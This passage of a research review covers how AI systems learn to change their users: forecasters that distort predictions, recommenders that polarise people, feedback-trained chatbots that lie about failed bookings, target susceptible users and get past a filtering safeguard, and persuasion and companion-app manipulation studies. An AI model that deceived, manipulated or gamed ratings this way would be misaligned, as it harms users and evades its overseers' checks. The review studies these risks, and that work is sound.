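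Nguyen's first example is a couple who went on holiday in Europe with one of his relatives. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they had not met their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

The worked example shows how capture differs from an incentive. Suppose the reward stays at 2, but the worker comes to value each measured hour for its own sake, as if it were worth another 2. She now spends nine hours on measured work and one on unmeasured work, just as she would if the institution had doubled her reward. If the institution then stops paying for *m*, a worker who was only responding to the reward goes back to spending all ten hours on unmeasured work. The captured worker still spends six hours on measured work, because she now wants a high number.

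Nguyen finds both responses in American legal education. He draws on a study of the *US News and World Report* law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Schools that followed a distinctive mission, such as serving poor communities nearby, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most abandoned their missions. Nguyen allows that this may simply be a case of perverse incentives, since the administrators' values need not have changed. But most prospective students seemed to care about the rankings directly. They assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the list showed which school that was.

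The evidence about the students comes partly from online discussions, which are a limited guide to motives. A student who cares about rank for its own sake may write the same thing as one who expects employers to care about it. Asking people about their values may not reveal their motives either. Nguyen describes an academic who sincerely says she cares about truth and understanding but judges each of her articles by its citations. Her stated values are unchanged, but she now relies on the metric to apply them.

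People can use a metric without undergoing value capture. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether she feels better, and stop if she does not. Someone who wants to become an immigration lawyer can choose a highly ranked law school for the influence it will bring and still weigh rank against other things she wants.

Value capture can also be voluntary. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want it to make them care about walking. Judged by their meta-preferences, meaning what they want to want, this change looks welcome. Nguyen accepts that it may be worth having, but argues that it has a drawback even when people consent to it, because they do better with values they have adjusted in light of their own experience. He was miserable when he tried to climb harder and harder rocks and happy once he looked for elegant routes instead, a change he could not have learned to make from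 the standard difficulty scale.

Nguyen thinks choosing better metrics would not be enough, because a large institution needs numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. In an example he takes from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so its size depended on the soil and the weather, and only people who knew the place could say how big it was. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, but an acre may feed a family in one valley and not in the next. Metrics lose this kind of local information even when people design them together, and Nguyen thinks the loss is sometimes worth accepting, for instance to reduce carbon emissions.

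### The objection from markets

A serious objection to treating any of this as a new problem is that people have always served ends they know nothing about, and it has usually been good for them. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of tin. If someone finds a new use for it, or a mine closes, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why. Hayek describes them as "instrumental" in the change, and marvels that they do the right thing without anyone giving an order.

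On this view, ignorance of purposes is an advantage. A manufacturer who had to investigate and approve every other use of tin would never make anything. Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, even says that the general good in a free society consists mainly of facilities for pursuing unknown purposes. Firms depend on ignorance too. A machinist can make the same part for years without knowing what it is for, and still be glad of the wage. A courier who accepts a fee from an AI agent seems no worse off than the manufacturer or the machinist.

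The objection works against the view that serving an unknown purpose is bad in itself. It is a weaker defence of rewards set by software, because the price of tin reflects the competing plans of everyone who buys or sells it, while a ranking score reflects one objective that a company chose. Hayek was arguing against central planners, who have to rely on statistics and therefore miss "the particular circumstances of time and place". The unmeasured hours in the worked example are a loss of this kind. Nguyen also cites Hayek to support his own argument, for the point that central decision-makers can serve only the average person.

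But Hayek accepted some planning. He described competition as planning by many separate people. A company that uses software to set its workers' fees is one of those planners, as long as it has competitors, so his defence of markets covers some uses of software. Critics can point to four differences, some of which also apply to ordinary firms.

Software is distinctive in that it can pursue a definite objective through terms that no person has considered. Nobody may then be accountable for those terms. A machinist can ask a manager why his rate has changed, and can sue the firm. If software found the rate by trial and error, there may be no manager who chose it or can explain it, although the software still has an owner who can be sued. This lack of accountability is not unique to software, since large firms also spread decisions so widely that nobody seems responsible for them, and nobody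 is accountable for the price of tin.

Software can also change the terms it offers very quickly. Hayek (1981), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, says that people can pursue their ends successfully because they know what to expect from one another. A courier whose fees change every hour may struggle to plan his week. This is less of a problem in most firms, where changing everyone's pay takes meetings and negotiations. But speed alone can't be the problem, since commodity prices also change by the minute and Hayek thought that rigid prices worked worse. Fast changes are more worrying when the software learns from each of the courier's responses while he finds out little about how it sets his fees.

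Tailoring pay to each person threatens the claim that people benefit. Suppose one courier would accept as little as 4 to carry a parcel and another would accept no less than 9. A company that needs both and pays a single fee has to offer 9, so the first courier gains 5. If software can estimate what each would accept, the company can offer the first 4 and the second 9. The parcels still arrive and both couriers still agree, but neither gains anything. Employers also do this when they negotiate salaries one by one, though they usually know less about each person and can't renegotiate for every task. The IEA (1968), a British free-market think tank, summarises Hayek's contrast between universal rules, which leave people free to use their knowledge for their own purposes, and rules that apply to particular people or serve the rulers' ends. A fee calculated for one courier is closer to a rule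 for particular people.

The last difference is weak exit, meaning that people cannot easily leave, and it applies fully to ordinary firms too. The only factory in a town can impose bad terms because its workers have nowhere else to go. Software can make leaving harder, for example when a driver's good ratings don't transfer to other apps. Where people can leave easily, the other three differences affect them less, because a company that offers couriers too little will run out of couriers. Some institutions cannot leave at all. A law school has no contract it can cancel with the magazine that ranks it, and it loses applicants if it ignores the ranking.

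## Simulations and training experiments: do systems learn to change their users?

A system may never learn to change people, even when doing so would benefit it. Researchers have mostly used simulated users to study whether systems learn such strategies in training, because experiments on real people are expensive and raise ethical problems. Simulation also lets researchers look up exactly what a user wants before and after interacting with the system, which is impossible with a real person.

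### A forecaster that makes its own job easier

Krueger and colleagues began with a test that has no users. In each round, a system predicts two random numbers, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so a system that doesn't try to influence them does best by predicting zero for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict.

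Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it reduces the next round's expected squared error by the variance of the other number, meaning its average squared distance from zero. If that variance is more than 0.25, the system can lower its total error by deliberately forecasting badly now. A feed would be doing something similar if it showed someone unwelcome content now to make her more predictable later.

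Ordinary training, which adjusts the predictions to reduce each round's error, almost never led the systems to distort their predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which the best fifth of the systems replaced the worst fifth. With large populations, the systems often learned to do this, and shorter intervals between selections also made it more likely.

In a companion test, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Constant cooperation averages 0 points a round, and constant defection averages minus 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the system to value only the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, training has started to reward investment in future rounds. Population-based training again had this effect.

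Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, even with no selection between systems. The system usually repeated its last move, so cooperative rounds tended to follow one another, and it credited the current move with a reward that the previous move had earned. This happened only from a particular starting point, and otherwise the system always learned to defect. Still, a designer can set a system's horizon to a single round and get behaviour that increases rewards in later rounds.

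Rotating the systems among copies of the environment brought the results of both tests nearly back to normal, except in a population of ten with selection after every round, where cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

The same remedy failed in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where a small neural network learned to predict clicks. Showing a user an article always increased that user type's interest in the topic. It also made users of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. In a typical run, one type of user made up the whole audience after a few hundred rounds.

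Krueger and colleagues measured the drift in interests as the cosine distance between each user type's initial and current interests, which is zero if the mix of interests is unchanged and grows as the mix changes. Over 20 runs, the distance grew faster and further with population-based training than without it. They plot the drift without stating a figure, but a figure would be of little use for judging the effect on real readers, because the researchers set how much each article changed a user. The comparison between training methods is more informative. Among systems with less than 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Above that level it changed them more, so it seems that a system had to be fairly accurate before selection could reward it for changing its users.

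Rotation did not noticeably change the drift. Krueger and colleagues think rotation does not suit this setting because the copies of the audience develop differently, so what works in one may not work in another. This is discouraging for real platforms, whose audiences also differ.

### A recommender that polarises people before pleasing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that chose among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source for each of 30 recommendations in a sequence. It used Q-learning to maximise clicks over the whole sequence, whereas the news recommender described above only predicted clicks.

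Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five simulated users, each with some probability of clicking on articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for the other two. The moderately left-wing user began at 0.3 for the left, 0.25 for the centre and 0.1 for the right. Two right-wing users mirrored them, and a centrist clicked on centrist articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2. Whenever a partisan user received an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied their probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor averaging more than 1, up to a limit of 0.75. This rule was loosely based on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The recommender had access only to its past recommendations and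 the resulting clicks.

The system learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed them mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed what type of user they were. In the second quarter it switched to right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist, whom no article could polarise, got mostly centrist articles, so the system showed unwelcome articles only where they would lead to more clicks later. The pattern also appeared with four users whom the system had not been trained on.

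Kasirzadeh and Evans show the size of the effect only in graphs, but their settings limit how large it can be. Suppose eight right-wing articles raised the strongly left-wing user's click probability all the way from 0.4 to 0.75. Showing those eight instead of left-wing articles would lose 2.4 clicks, and the higher probability would gain 5.25 over the last 15 recommendations. The net gain would be just under three clicks in 30 recommendations.

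Even that overstates the system's potential gain over a sensible alternative. A simple policy that recommended the first ten articles at random, then kept to the source that had done best, did about as well. It also polarised users a little, because some of its random articles came from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training repeatedly produced deliberate polarisation when a much less manipulative policy would have done nearly as well.

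It is less clear whether a real platform's system would do the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because, given enough experience, it provably converges on the best available policy, so it will find even a slight advantage. The versions built on large neural networks, which they consider more practical at industrial scale, have no such guarantee and might miss an advantage this small.

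### Forecasting the shift and penalising it

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested their proposed penalty in a simulation that represented users' tastes as directions on a circle. All the users started near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, which made it easier to get engagement from them. Users gradually adopted tastes that suited the content they expected to see.

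A neural network learned from 7,500 records, each listing what a user saw and chose over ten rounds. The records did not include users' tastes, but the network estimated them almost as accurately as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. It also predicted fairly well how those tastes would develop under a recommender absent from its data.

Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders with short and long horizons, with and without the penalty. The table shows their scores when training and evaluation used the true rules. The middle columns show how the same content scores under the tastes users started with, and under the "natural" tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The totals are the published ones and differ slightly from the sums of the rounded entries.

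| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one and drove users' tastes into one small region. Judged by their original tastes, the content they ended up consuming had slightly negative value. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

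The penalised long-horizon recommender has the highest total, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that total. It produced 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised version. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

A company would also have to rely on the learned model, since it has no access to the true rules. When Carroll and colleagues used that model for training, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored a total of 3.36 under the true rules, but the model estimated 7.17. The penalised one scored 15.52, and the model estimated 15.15. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the harmful, unpenalised one was about twice the true score. That would be good enough for choosing between two recommenders, but risky for deciding whether a single one is safe.

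The method also requires an assumption about how tastes translate into choices, although it tolerated some error in that assumption. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, which it would not do in every real setting.

### Chatbots trained for approval

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among existing items, a chatbot can write something different for every user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. Another copy of the model played most of the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted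 as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like those with a thumbs up and less likely to write replies like those with a thumbs down. The next round used new conversations.

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings:

- People with a problem such as gambling talked to a therapy chatbot, and rated it highly if it encouraged them.
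- People asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error.
- People wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
- People asked political questions and liked replies that agreed with them.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few cycles. The chatbot told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of what they were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medicines from work, it praised the plan and advised her on how to hide it.

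Most of this behavior exploits weaknesses users already had. Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming" and think "tampering" fits deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences. The advice setting comes closest to the incentive that causal diagrams describe, because there the chatbot raised its later ratings by changing what the user did.

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of therapy users who were susceptible in this way. The chatbot received notes suggesting that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on it and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of susceptible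 users fell, so it may also occur below 2 per cent.

The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a version where susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to do this even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another version, nothing distinguished the two groups until the conversation was under way. There, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others. It still identified many of its targets, but made far more mistakes.

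Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they tried conversations of up to ten turns instead of one or two, although the theory suggests that longer horizons should make harm worse. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory. But a chatbot does not need a long-term plan to learn this behaviour, since the therapy conversations consisted of a single reply.

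### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up to 75 per cent of the total. The safety data did improve the chatbot's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to detect.

Those tests were poor at detecting manipulation anyway. They often showed no change in chatbots that had learned to manipulate every susceptible user they met. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. A test is unlikely to trigger the behaviour if it lacks the cues that identify those users.

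Another safeguard used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this steering. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

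Reading a chatbot's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes openly planned to manipulate people for their own benefit. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it can't show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

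### What later work has added

These were small models from 2024. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about how the much more capable models of 2026 would respond to the same training.

Later studies have mostly changed the kind of feedback rather than repeated the experiment. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report that misalignment can emerge when language models compete for an audience's approval. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) examines whether feedback has to be exploitable for misalignment to emerge. In one of its experiments, a model learns continuously from simulated users who offer brief praise or harmless requests about style, and who accept refusals without objection. The paper claims more broadly that a model can drift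 away from its intended behaviour under such benign training. If so, screening out susceptible users would not be enough to prevent drift, though the drift need not involve manipulation.

The most useful addition is a study of real people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbots' replies. Two years after giving the ratings, 530 of these people talked with four unlabelled chatbots: the original model, one trained on everyone's ratings, one also adapted to the person's own ratings, and one given a written description of the person.

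People preferred the two versions trained on ratings, which were also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. So training on real people's approval can make a model flatter users more, as training on simulated approval did. The rest of the earlier result remains untested on people, because Kirk and colleagues trained their models on a fixed set of past ratings, and the models could not try new tactics on users and learn from the reactions.

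Adapting to each individual brought only a small improvement over the pooled ratings. This does not rule out effective targeting of a few people, because a tactic that works on 2 per cent of the 530 people, or about 11, would barely change the average.

### What a simulated user can stand in for

Kirk and colleagues also ran their experiment with GPT-4o playing each of the 530 participants. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in broadly the same order as the real ones. They were much worse at predicting an individual's judgements, agreeing with each person far less consistently than people agreed with themselves. The simulated users also raised different topics, resembled one another more than real people do, and were more easily influenced by a reply's position on the screen. Their conversations also developed differently over several turns.

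These are serious weaknesses for research on manipulation, which depends on who is susceptible and how they react as a conversation continues. Simulators may improve. El and Zou see promise in training language models with simulated users, and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains simulators to write messages that are hard to tell from a real user's. But that paper leaves open whether the reasoning behind the messages resembles a person's, so a simulator that writes just like a lonely man might still not respond to months of flattery as he would.

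In all four of the main experiments, the researchers decided how users could be influenced, a limitation that more realistic writing would not remove. Krueger and colleagues made interest rise with exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing articles polarise people, Carroll and colleagues made some tastes easier to satisfy, and Williams and colleagues instructed a model to reward bad advice. The experiments are evidence that common training methods can find and exploit such weaknesses where they exist, without anyone intending it, but not that real people have them.

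Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small minority of users to give such feedback. This reply is persuasive but limited. One person in fifty could plausibly give a thumbs up to a chatbot that told him to keep gambling, and a company that trained directly on such ratings would reward that advice.

The simulations don't show how often deployed systems learn to give such advice. That depends on what companies train on, how much weight they give users' ratings relative to other signals, and what else they check for. Every simulated conversation also gave the system an incentive to behave badly, since the booking tool never worked and every therapy user had a problem to indulge. On a real service, such conversations would be mixed with requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets, and training might pick up the pattern more slowly or not at all. A simulation also cannot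 establish how far a real person would follow the advice. That has to be tested with people, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does so with participants in the United States, Britain and India.

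## Laboratory experiments: how far machines can steer human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used software to find weaknesses in how people decide from records of real choices, rather than building weaknesses into simulated users. They then tested whether the software could exploit those weaknesses in new participants.

### Steering with rewards

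In the first task, a participant repeatedly chooses between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. Before each choice, a program decides whether each square would pay a cent. After choosing, she sees a smiley face if her square paid and a sad face if it didn't. The program tries to make her choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole task, so it can't reward only the target.

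Dezfouli and colleagues built this program in two steps. They first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary, so that it could predict which square a person would choose next from their earlier choices and rewards. They then froze this model and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, against it, rewarding the adversary each time the model chose the target. They used a model because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too long.

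The researchers then recruited 157 new participants online. The model tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used the model's state to place the rewards. Participants chose the target square 70 per cent of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

Simulations against the model suggest that the adversary tended to place the target's rewards when the player was likely to choose the target and see them, and the other square's rewards when she was likely to miss them. Once she had settled on the target, an occasional reward was enough to keep her there. The tactics were specific to people, since an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the model of human choice to pick the target only 58 per cent of the time.

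This is the clearest experimental case of people serving an objective they did not know about. Participants received the promised payment for every smiley face, and they responded sensibly to the rewards they saw. The steering may not have cost them any money, because someone who always chose the target would earn 25 cents, the same as the average for someone who tossed a coin before each choice.

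The second task was less open to influence. Participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about how the participant was doing. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 participants averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

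In the third task, a participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with a trustee. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee returned as much as it chose. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings as trustee, made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 participants than a trustee that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap between them. The same method can serve a fair aim or a selfish one, and the early repayments look much the same to the investor either way.

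### Advisers with a hidden aim

Language models can also steer people by giving advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 participants consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o about either purchases or emotional problems. In each of three imaginary situations, participants rated four options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One option suited the situation best and the other three were harmful. A harmful product, for instance, might look cheap but require a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

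The control group's assistant had instructions to act in the user's interest. A second assistant had a hidden objective that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best option. A third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics.

In purchasing decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant. The figure for the neutral assistant is 28 per cent in the paper's results and 36 per cent in its abstract, but both are far below 60 per cent. In emotional decisions, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative assistants and 13 per cent with the neutral one.

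Few participants seem to have suspected an ulterior motive. In the purchase scenarios, 13 per cent of those with the second assistant and 29 per cent of those with the third mentioned signs of one. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent of either group did. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts. Still, at least three-quarters of every group described their assistant as helpful.

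These participants chose imaginary products for an imaginary buyer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, also measured what people did. The company's Gemini 3 Pro model argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. In one group, the model was told to pursue this goal covertly, using tactics such as appeals to fear and false urgency. In another, it also had a covert goal but was given no list of tactics and was told not to deceive people or invent facts. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading.

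Both versions of the model changed people's views on policies and investments more than the cards did. The results on health were mixed. The version with tactics persuaded more people to switch sides, but the version without tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views.

Changes in behaviour were less common. Each topic had one test of commitment in principle, such as signing a petition, and one that involved money, such as giving up part of a bonus. Only two of the six measures differed significantly between the groups. People who had talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition and to invest a bonus, but not to donate to a policy cause or pay for a supplement. The choices seemed real to participants, but the researchers had invented the organisations, funds and supplements, and told them so afterwards. They measured everything in the same session,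 so the study doesn't show whether any change lasted.

### Keeping people after they say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and most make more money the longer people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first examined how such apps respond when a user leaves. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and say goodbye. On five popular apps, 37 per cent of 1,000 farewells received a reply that two coders judged emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies in 200 farewells.

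The audit shows that chatbots on sale to the public behave this way without prompting from researchers. It cannot establish whether the companies wrote these replies into their products or whether training for engagement produced them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. The instructions told them to say goodbye at the end of that time, and said they could leave after the chatbot replied or stay as long as they liked. The control group's chatbot wished them a peaceful day. The other groups' chatbots each used one of five manipulative replies from the audit, including "I exist solely for you, remember?" and one that acted out grabbing the user by the arm.

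All five replies kept people in the chat longer. The most effective was a promise to say "one more thing" before the user left. People who received it stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages in the control group. The other four kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after only a five-minute chat.

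People who received the "one more thing" reply were more curious than the control group but expected no more enjoyment from continuing, so expected enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. Other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, including one who suggested talking again after eight o'clock when the chatbot said it was grabbing them by the arm.

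However, these people had said goodbye because the experiment required it. A user with a train to catch might be harder to detain.

The most effective reply, the promise of "one more thing", also caused the least resentment. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people a single exchange and asked how they would react. The pretended grab and the plea of existing solely for the user made people much more inclined to quit the app and criticise it. The promise of "one more thing" did not, though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to detect harmful tactics might therefore miss this one.

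### Persuading better than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI persuasion compares with human persuasion. In three of its four experiments, 4,055 people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The AI was one of six models from four companies, instructed to persuade by providing information. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human, although they could presumably tell that it favoured one side.

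The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
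| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 16 hours of research and 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual debater, canvasser or other persuader outperformed the AI by a statistically significant margin.

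In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. With 2,888 participants, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But text may not suit the canvassers, who normally talk to donors.

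The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

### Argument or manipulation?

Crude manipulation seems to have added little to these effects. In the Google DeepMind study's policy conversations, Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30 per cent of its replies when instructed to use them and in 9 per cent when given only the goal, but the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that disparaged opponents were more likely to. These are only correlations, and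 the model may have resorted to guilt with people who were already resisting. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, however, the list of psychological tactics also made no difference to the rate of harmful decisions.

Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study thought their adviser was on their side. They may have weighed its advice carefully, but they could not take into account that it earned points for harming them, and hardly anyone who knew this would agree to such an adviser. Hiding the aim was enough to bypass their judgement, however reasonable the conversation sounded. The results therefore do not mean that people were following good arguments.

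Hackenburg and colleagues' results are harder to classify. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation, or about 12 when limited to human length and speed. People could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

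There are at least three possible explanations for why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are persuasion by argument, provided the claims are true. The third bypasses judgement, because people respond to how many claims there seem to be instead of assessing the case. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

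In Dezfouli and colleagues' first task, the adversary influenced people without argument. It controlled which rewards they noticed, and they learned from those rewards. The companion apps come closest to manipulation in the ordinary sense, since their replies used people's curiosity and politeness to delay them when they kept saying they wanted to go.

### Small stakes, paid volunteers and instructed models

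All of these experiments had low stakes. The largest possible donation to Save the Children was £1, and no participant bore the consequences of a bad purchase. People may think harder, and be harder to steer, when deciding about their own savings or vote. The Google DeepMind results give this some support, because beliefs changed more readily than behaviour. But people often make everyday decisions with as little thought as these participants did, and a platform with millions of users can gain a lot by steering small decisions.

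The participants were also paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues' policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they acknowledge that such attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. The AI's advantage over humans was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it did not depend on one unusual kind of volunteer, but this does not show how the AI would affect people who would never have started the conversation. Nationality can also matter. In the Google DeepMind study, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

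Volunteers may also report the change of opinion they think researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those in the policy experiments responded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85 per cent, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to be mere politeness towards researchers. But when participants received another £1 after four and a half months, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

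A short-lived effect can still be enough when a system needs a person to act only once, such as by buying something, signing a document or donating. The short duration matters more when the aim is a lasting change in what people believe or want, because the system would have to repeat its influence. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of daily conversations would add up over several months.

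The most important limitation is that researchers gave the systems their aims. The language models followed prompts, and only Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries learned their own tactics through training. The experiments therefore show what such systems can do to people when given a goal, not how often they would do it unasked. This limitation matters less where someone has a reason to supply the goal, because Sabour and colleagues' simpler manipulative assistant was effective without a list of tactics. Training could also give systems such a goal unintentionally, as it did for the chatbots that learned from simulated users' ratings.

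## Field experiments: what ranked feeds do to their users

In the laboratory, researchers had to give the systems an aim, but social media companies have already given their feeds one, mostly engagement. Researchers can therefore study the effects of that aim by changing what real users see. A feed may change people, or it may only detect what they already like and show them more of it.

Much of the recent evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter, where users can choose between two feeds. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. In the algorithmic feed, software selects and orders posts, including some from accounts they do not follow.

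### What engagement ranking selects

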